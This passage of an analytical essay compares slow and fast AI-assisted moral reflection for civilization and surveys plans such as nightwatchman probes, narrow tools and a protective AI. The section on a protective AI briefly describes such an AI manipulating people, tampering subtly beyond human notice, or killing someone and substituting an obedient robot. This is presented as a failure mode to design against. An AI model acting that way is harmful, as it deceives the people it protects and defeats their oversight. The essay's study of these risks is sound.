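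The choice is also wider than building the machines today or in 10,000 years. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, works out when to stop waiting for a safer system. The model multiplies humanity's chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting helps for as long as the chance of success grows proportionally faster than the background hazard reduces the chance of surviving. If the transition risk shrinks at a steady rate *k*, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

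*h*/(*h* + *k*)

If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the transition risk shrinks by 10 percent a year, waiting reduces the total risk until the transition risk falls to about 1 percent. For a secure society with a hazard of one in a million per year, that threshold is 0.001 percent. A transition risk that started at 10 percent would take about 90 years to fall that far, so a society hoping to save 10,000 years would give up less than 1 percent of the saving by waiting. This assumes that safety research keeps making progress at the same rate, which it may not. If progress stopped at a transition risk of 2 percent, saving 10,000 years would not justify the risk for a secure society, because its hazard over that time would total only about 1 percent.

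Binder's model also implies that if the background hazard can never fall below some positive level, a civilization should eventually launch the system however dangerous it is, because a civilization that waits forever will certainly be destroyed. This conclusion applies to a pause that might become permanent, but not to a reflection of fixed length.

### Errors that people can correct

A mistaken conclusion does much less harm if people notice it before they do anything irreversible. Suppose a fast reflection has a 20 percent chance of reaching a conclusion that would halve the value of the future. If nobody could correct it, the expected loss would be 10 percent of that value. If people had a 90 percent chance of noticing and correcting it in time, the expected loss would be 1 percent. At a hazard of one in a million per year, saving 10,000 years justifies an expected loss of about 1 percent,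 which matches the second figure and is a tenth of the first.

Where a correction can reach settlers, an error can also be fixed after settlement with little loss. If settlers wasted a star's resources for 1,000 years and then changed course, they would lose about as much as if they had arrived 1,000 years late, or around one part in ten million. Any suffering they had caused would be an additional loss. But a correction may never reach ships that have already left, so the shortcut error depends heavily on how soon ships leave after the reflection ends.

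Some writers expect civilizations to correct themselves. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought compares this idea to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1 percent of possible value would gradually improve until it achieved 90 percent. If so, even a rather poor fast reflection would do, as long as it avoided the worst outcomes. Forethought thinks such convergence is unlikely. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of losing their present goals. A moral error is much harder to reverse when the people in power benefit from it.

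### How long to keep thinking

A civilization that can choose how much calendar time to spend on reflection needs to know when another year of thought stops being worthwhile. *With the Future of the World in Your Hands* studies this with a bet. A player starts with a 50 percent chance of being right and can raise it to at most 95 percent by thinking. A correct answer wins a sum of money and a wrong one loses the same amount. In the second version, the winnings are an investment that grows over time, so each year of thought gives up a year of growth. Someone who needs ten years to learn half of what they will ever learn should think for about three years if the investment grows by 30 percent a year, and for one year if it grows by 100 percent.

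The size of the bet makes no difference. Doubling it doubles both the value of a better answer and the cost of delay. The same is true of reflection, where the size of the universe cancels out. If *k* is the rate of learning, the essay's figures fit the formula

best thinking time = ln(1 + *k*/*g*)/*k*

For a civilization, the yearly loss from delay is the hazard plus the waste, *h* + *w*, instead of the growth of an investment. At a hazard of one in a million per year, the same learner should think for about 160 years. If waste were the only loss, the best thinking time would be about 290 years. The yearly loss is 10,000 times smaller in the second case, but the best thinking time less than doubles because the learner learns nearly everything in the first century or two.

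Reflecting for many thousands of years makes sense only if moral learning is slow. If halving the remaining error took 1,000 years, the best thinking time at a hazard of one in a million a year would be about 9,400 years. A fast reflection could shorten the halving time and so cut this drastically. But the model assumes that thinking always brings the player closer to the right answer, whereas an error shared by every copy of a philosopher might never shrink.

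In the essay's last version, the growth rate rises from 8 percent a year today towards an economic explosion in 2047. The player should then spend most of the remaining time thinking, because a delay loses less now than it will later. A civilization that expected its hazard to rise would have a similar reason to do its thinking early.

### Present people and nearby rivals

For someone who counts only people alive now, nearly all the benefit of speed comes from the first century saved. An error about distant galaxies would not harm these people unless they cared about it.

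Giving this view a little weight has a limited effect on the result. Suppose someone gives it a credence of 1 percent and averages the shares of value lost on each view. For 10,000 years saved at a hazard of one in a million, the acceptable transition risk rises from about 1 percent to 2 percent. Adding up lives instead of averaging shares would leave it at about 1 percent.

Alien rivals would change the answer only if they were very close. At the highest waste rate from the model of expanding civilizations, 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ per year, saving 10,000 years still justifies an error of less than 0.01 percent. To justify an error of 1.5 percent, humanity would have to meet the aliens only a million years after setting out. If both expanded at nearly the speed of light, the aliens' home would be within about two million light years of ours, closer than the Andromeda galaxy.

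Human rivals could matter far more. Suppose each century of the pause brings a 1 percent chance that a breakaway group settles space first and wastes half the reachable galaxies. Over 10,000 years, the chance of this happening is 63 percent, and the expected loss is 32 percent of the galaxies. If a fast reflection let everyone else leave before such a group appeared, it could justify errors that lose about that much. If the breakaway group would use the galaxies about as well as anyone else, the expected loss from waiting would be close to zero.

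The danger is that every group can reason this way. The usual theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that people will delay a risky, irreversible choice. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are instead speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan models their race as a game in which each side wants to move first. Under Binder's formula, a government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year should launch once the transition risk falls to about 9 percent, even if humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it reached 1 percent. Progress in safety research could therefore raise the total risk by making a launch attractive to a frightened government too soon.

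### Published estimates of the value of reflection

No published estimate compares a slow reflection directly with a fast one, but two compare better values with a better chance of survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as "Surviving" multiplied by "Flourishing". Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. With illustrative values of 80 percent for Surviving and 10 percent for Flourishing, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as an extra point of Surviving. Across the paper's range of reasonable estimates, the ratio runs from 1.3 to 99.

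By this measure, a fast reflection that raised Surviving from 80 to 87 percent but lowered Flourishing from 10 to 9 percent would make the future slightly worse, since the product would fall from 8 to 7.8 percent. The break-even table allows larger errors because they are measured against the value the slow reflection would achieve, which the table counts as the full value. If the slow reflection would achieve only a tenth of the attainable value, every error in the table would be a tenth as large as a share of attainable value. At a hazard of one in a million per year, saving 10,000 years would then justify an error of only a tenth of a percentage point.

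The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about arguing for speed because hazard is high. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. If someone learns that they have prevented a catastrophe, the chance that they live in the badly run world rises to 95 percent, and the expected value of Flourishing drops from 10 percent to 1.9 percent. Similarly, a civilization in enough danger to need a fast reflection may be one that would carry it out badly. If so, *h* and *e* would tend to be high together, and treating them as independent would make speed look too attractive.

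In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, Arel (2025) asks whether an extra person should work on reflection or on AI safety. "Optimal reflection" means whichever process for working out humanity's strategy has the highest expected value, which could be a long reflection or CEV. Arel tentatively finds that work on reflection is currently about five times as valuable, mainly because roughly 1,200 people work on AI safety and 100 or fewer on reflection. Arel published the summary to find reviewers and does not endorse its conclusions.

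The draft's break-even point is easier to check than the factor of five. If success in each field is equally easy to influence, and a successful reflection makes the future ten times as valuable, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the chance of survival is 44 percent and the chance of a successful reflection is 33 percent. These figures fit a simple formula. Let *s* be the chance of survival, *p* the chance that survivors reflect successfully, and *m* the factor by which success multiplies value. The future is then worth

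*s*[1 + (*m* − 1)*p*]

At this break-even point, work on reflection would be only a third more valuable than work on safety, even if *m* were infinite. Humanity has to survive to reflect, so a larger benefit from reflection also makes survival more valuable.

This formula also gives the time that a faster but less reliable reflection must save to break even. Suppose a slow reflection has a 50 percent chance of success, a fast one has a 45 percent chance, and success makes the future ten times as valuable (*m* = 10). The fast reflection's expected value is 8 percent lower, so at a hazard of one in a million per year it would have to save about 85,000 years. If *m* were infinite, it would have to save about 105,000 years.

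Nobody has measured either chance of success. *Beyond Maxipok* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that humanity will almost certainly need a good reflective process to reach a great outcome, but that it does not yet understand what such a process requires and so should not plan to commit to a particular version. At a hazard of one in a million per year, spending a century comparing methods would lose about 0.01 percent of the future's value. In the example above, raising the chance of a successful reflection by 0.01 percentage points would more than make up for that loss.

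## Plans that combine speed with caution

The break-even inequality compares an entirely slow reflection with an entirely fast one, but a civilization could do some steps quickly and others slowly. It might launch ships before deciding what to do with the galaxies, or spend centuries checking ideas that simulations produced in a few years. The table shows which quantity each of the main plans lowers.

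| Plan | Mainly lowers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Expand while reflecting | Waste rate, *w* | Ships that keep resources in reserve and obey later orders |
| Simulate first, check slowly | Shortcut error, *e* | A society able to reject the advice |
| Let many simulated reflections judge one another | Shortcut error, *e* | A sound way to count their judgments |
| Reflect with narrow tools | Transition risk, *r* | A ban on superintelligence that lasts for centuries |
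| Have AI protect people while they deliberate | Background hazard, *h* | An AI that is safe to trust with that much power |

### Claiming galaxies before deciding how to use them

Delay wastes resources mainly because galaxies pass out of reach, so a civilization could avoid nearly all of the waste by launching ships now and sending them instructions later. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive the instructions.

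In most cases the orders would arrive before the ships. Suppose the ships travel at 99 percent of the speed of light and the reflection takes 10,000 years. A radio message sent when the reflection ends would overtake them 990,000 light years from home and reach the Andromeda galaxy about 15,000 years before the ship bound for it. Only ships bound for destinations in and around the Milky Way would have to wait for orders, and they would wait at most 10,000 years.

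However, the plan saves very little, because a 10,000-year delay wastes only about two parts in a million of the future's value. If launching early had a one-in-100,000 chance of permanently ruining the future, the expected loss would be about five times what the plan saved. Human rivals are a better reason to launch early. In the earlier example, a breakaway group might settle space first and waste half the galaxies. The expected loss was 32 percent, and a joint early launch might prevent most of that.

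Early ships would not fully protect the reflection from disaster. If a catastrophe destroyed civilization on Earth, the orders would never come, so the ships would need fallback instructions. To write those, people would have to answer some of the questions they had hoped to leave open.

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* also argues for reflecting and expanding at the same time. Every step in a long chain of reasoning may contain a mistake, so people need to test their conclusions in the world. If each step had a 1 percent chance of error, a chain of 100 steps would have only a 37 percent chance of being free of errors. This is a good reason to run experiments, but distant galaxies are a poor place for them, because news from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to come back, after an outward journey at least as long. Communities in the solar system could report within hours. Experiments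 there would fit the advice of a commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, who recommends inching forward, watching what happens, and then deliberating about the next step.

A more serious objection is that launching the ships would settle who owns what. Even if they leave without a theory of value, someone will have the authority to send them orders. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, and even if they later traded some away, the first allocation would strongly influence the final one. A finders-keepers rule would let the groups with the most power at launch keep it, and an auction would do the same for the richest.

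Conflict could also start within the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a country or company that seized such resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting them. A November 2026 podcast episode, summarized in Forethought's *ForeWord*, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by attacking launch sites. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that if groups rush to settle space independently, humanity may find it far harder to agree on a period of reflection.

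### Agreeing on rules before launch

People could reduce these dangers by agreeing on a few rules before any ships leave and working out the rest of their values afterwards. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops such a plan from an idea by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Every ship would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a short universal code. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony and let no ship leave without a copy of itself. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's property, burning up stars to win a race for territory, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Otherwise the settlers could govern themselves.

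Authorities at home could send the nightwatchmen new rules, so the same system could presumably keep most of a galaxy's resources in reserve until the reflection ended. But the nightwatchmen would have to travel with the first ships capable of starting a race, because rogue settlers might outrun or overpower any nightwatchmen sent later. People would therefore have to delay the launch until they had agreed on the code. If that took a century, the waste would be about two parts in a hundred million.

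The code would itself be a form of lock-in. If it covered too much and was hard to change, it could end moral progress, and if it covered too little or was easy to change, rogue settlers would find a way around it. The nightwatchmen would also need to be almost perfectly reliable, because one failure could destroy everything, if physics allows it. With a million settled systems in each of 20 billion galaxies, there would be 2 × 10¹⁶ nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, each would need a chance of failure below 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Identical nightwatchmen might all have the same bug, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

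MacAskill's proposals start with laws and treaties on Earth. One is a treaty clause that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. Negotiators might accept it without much argument today, because few of them expect such travel soon. Once they do expect it, they may have only a few years to reach an agreement.

MacAskill would also make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat began with an interim agreement, which helped to persuade governments outside the United States to join, and started negotiating a permanent one after five years. For a society of fast minds, the limit could be a set amount of computation instead of a date. At a speedup of 1,000, a law that lasted 20 calendar years would bind emulated people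 for 20,000 subjective years.

But an expiry date can't bring back a ship that has already left, and a government with temporary powers may use them to stay in office. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then another 40. Ten periods, each twice as long as the one before, would total 10,230 years, longer than most versions of the long reflection.

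### Fast advice and slow approval

A society could also treat the results of a fast reflection as advice. Suppose emulated philosophers completed 10,000 subjective years of thought in 40 calendar years, and living people then spent 300 years deciding what to accept. At a hazard of one in a million per year, the review would lose about 0.03 percent of the future's value. With a shortcut error of 0.5 percent, the review would be worthwhile if it removed more than 6 percent of that error. At a hazard of one in six per century, the review would lose 42 percent of the future's value, which is more than it could gain even by removing the whole error.

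Christiano expects explosive economic growth within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner, but would still like many people to go on living in ways that we would recognize. They would raise new generations and revise their norms gradually, perhaps faster than in the past but never so fast that they became disoriented. AI would do a great deal in the wider universe, while this slower community kept control of humanity's direction. Christiano thinks people will eventually hand decisions over to AI, but only after its thinking has stopped seeming crazy to them.

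The review only helps if people can reject the advisers' recommendations. If everyone relies on the advisers to explain the advice, they could accept a persuasive mistake in the first year, and the remaining 299 years would add little. Reviewers would need some AI systems with different training and some communities that did without AI advice. They could also try the less drastic recommendations in a few places first. Even then, they might reject a correct conclusion because it was strange, and so bring back a mistake that the fast reflection had avoided.

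The AI Futures Project has proposed a much shorter period of caution. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors says that people should mostly hand the hardest questions to AI at that stage. The same author concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and might not happen by default. In the scenario, people first spend a long time with AI of roughly human ability, which could let them learn how far to trust its philosophical advice. A delay until 2040 would waste almost nothing, but roughly 800 million people now alive would die before then if nobody cured ageing.

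### Letting simulated reflections judge one another

Simulated reflections could also check each other, which would take much less calendar time than a review by living people. In one proposal, an AI considers many possible histories of a long reflection and asks the people in each history how legitimate the others are. It gives more weight to judgments from histories that are rated more legitimate. Each history's weight therefore depends on the others, so the AI looks for a self-consistent set of weights.

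Suppose there are two careful histories and one in which a cult takes over, and each divides its votes between the other two. Each careful history gives 90 percent of its votes to the other careful history and 10 percent to the cult history, which splits its own votes evenly. If each history's votes are weighted in proportion to the support it receives, the only consistent weights are about 45 percent for each careful history and 9 percent for the cult history.

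The method can't determine the weights if the histories form closed groups. If two careful histories vote only for each other and two cults do the same, any division of weight between the pairs is consistent, including one that gives everything to the cults. Someone would have to choose among these divisions using a standard from outside the system. Agreement among the histories would also prove little if the model that generated them gave them all the same blind spot.

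The proposal would let the AI intervene inside a simulated history, for instance to stop a hostile AI from taking over, because a reflection that ended in a takeover would not be legitimate. Predicting long debates accurately may require enough detail to create people who matter morally. The proposal allows for this and would give the most detail to the most legitimate histories, so that they become part of the good future instead of a calculation about it. People in the less legitimate histories might still suffer just so that the histories can be compared.

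### Stopping at narrow tools

Ord would avoid the transition risk by leaving superintelligence unbuilt and reflecting with tools such as theorem provers and reference works. The case for superintelligence weakens as these tools improve. Without the tools, superintelligence would shorten the reflection from 10,000 years to 40, which at a hazard of one in a million per year justifies a combined transition risk and shortcut error of just under 1 percent. If narrow tools had already shortened the reflection to 1,000 years, superintelligence would save only 960 years, and the combined loss would have to be less than 0.1 percent.

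The world would have to agree on where to stop AI development. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks supporters of a pause need to offer a concrete picture, such as continuing to use the AI of 2031 to cure cancer and bring everyone up to an American middle-class standard of living, while restricting anything more advanced. Another commenter argues that people have barely begun to learn what existing language models can do, because new ones arrive every few months. If so, a society could keep getting better at reflection for years after it stopped building stronger AI. But these models are general-purpose, so relying on them would give up some of the safety that Ord sees in narrow tools.

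Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. MacAskill suggests that governments limit the number of chips or power stations built each year, since other countries could check compliance. The United States could pledge first and China could follow, with each free to stop if the other cheated. Better software is much harder to detect, and might eventually make superintelligence possible on the permitted chips. Governments might enforce the limits for decades, but a reflection with narrow tools could take a thousand years or more.

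### Guarding people while they deliberate

Christiano would accept advanced AI and use it to make a slow reflection safer. The AI would keep people safe, let them deliberate however they liked, and preserve as many options as it could. Once they knew what they wanted, it would carry out their wishes. The plan relies on what living people actually decide, rather than on a hypothetical deliberation like the one in his formalization of indirect normativity. He expects this plan to be safer and easier to build.

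Such an AI could make a long wait much safer. If it lowered the yearly risk from one in a million to one in a hundred million, the total risk over 10,000 years would fall from about 1 percent to 0.01 percent. A society that was already fairly secure should therefore accept the plan only if building the AI added a transition risk of less than about 1 percent, though a society in greater danger could accept more.

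The AI must have no incentive to manipulate the people it protects. Christiano suggests that people judge, over short periods such as an hour, how much of their value they have lost by becoming who they now are. Much later, when they are wiser, they score what the AI has done. The AI tries to maximize the product of all these scores, so a single score near zero drastically lowers the result. If it added the scores instead, it could kill someone, replace them with an obedient robot, and make up for one terrible hour with millions of good ones.

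Multiplication also makes the measure very sensitive to gradual change. Ten thousand years contain about 88 million hours, so a loss of one part in a billion per hour compounds to about 8 percent. The people giving the hourly scores would have to understand their surroundings as well as the AI does, or they might not notice subtle tampering. Christiano considers this the main unsolved part of the problem.

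In 2021, Christiano described a broader goal of separating deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who also want to work out what they value. They could agree to stop competing until they finish, but they would have to give up even economic growth that might help one of them later. If they kept competing, the pressure might push them to adopt whatever beliefs help them win. If each had a trustworthy AI to earn money and provide protection, they could think in peace while the AIs competed. The AIs could also claim distant resources in the meantime, which could reduce waste.

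Persuasion makes it hard to separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each could use the conversation to manipulate the other, and that risk might make both rush to become smarter. Deliberating separately would avoid this, but they might find it hard to trust each other when they met again. They would also lose the chance to make a fair agreement before either knew who would end up more powerful. Christiano suggests that the winner could later simulate what the loser would have done if they had won, and treat the loser accordingly.

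Competition can also correct mistakes. A community with terrible habits of reasoning would normally lose influence to others, but under this plan it could keep its share of the universe and waste it. Christiano finds this worrying, though he still favours the separation on balance. He suggests allowing safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. This would partly address the worry that people would face no consequences for bad ideas during a long pause.

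### Viatopia

MacAskill's most recent proposal is a more general goal that could include any of these plans. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society will probably reach a future close to the best possible. People could prepare society for such a future before they know or agree on what it should contain, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help.

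MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most past utopias now look terrible. Others would fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when superintelligence creates many large problems at once. For viatopia, MacAskill looks for things that would be useful whatever people later decided to aim for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help people choose well, including open options and debates in which better arguments tend to win. A summary of a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which on his account set a process for making decisions and left room for experiment.

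MacAskill describes the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. But viatopia is defined by where society is likely to end up, whether or not it pauses first. A society that reflected for ten years with trustworthy AI could qualify, while one that debated for 10,000 years might not if it was likely to destroy itself or settle on a bad answer. The two ideas may also differ in timing. Dai points out in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that MacAskill presents viatopia as something to aim for after superintelligence, while Ord wants the long reflection to come before it.

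Viatopia would lower both the background hazard and the chance of a lasting moral error, but the concept does not show how to achieve either. It is also hard to tell whether a society is on track for a near-best future without knowing roughly what such a future would be. MacAskill's list of useful conditions, which he calls provisional, is a partial answer, but some of the conditions conflict. For example, society should keep its options open, but its institutions should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That stability would make it hard to fix a serious flaw if people later found one.
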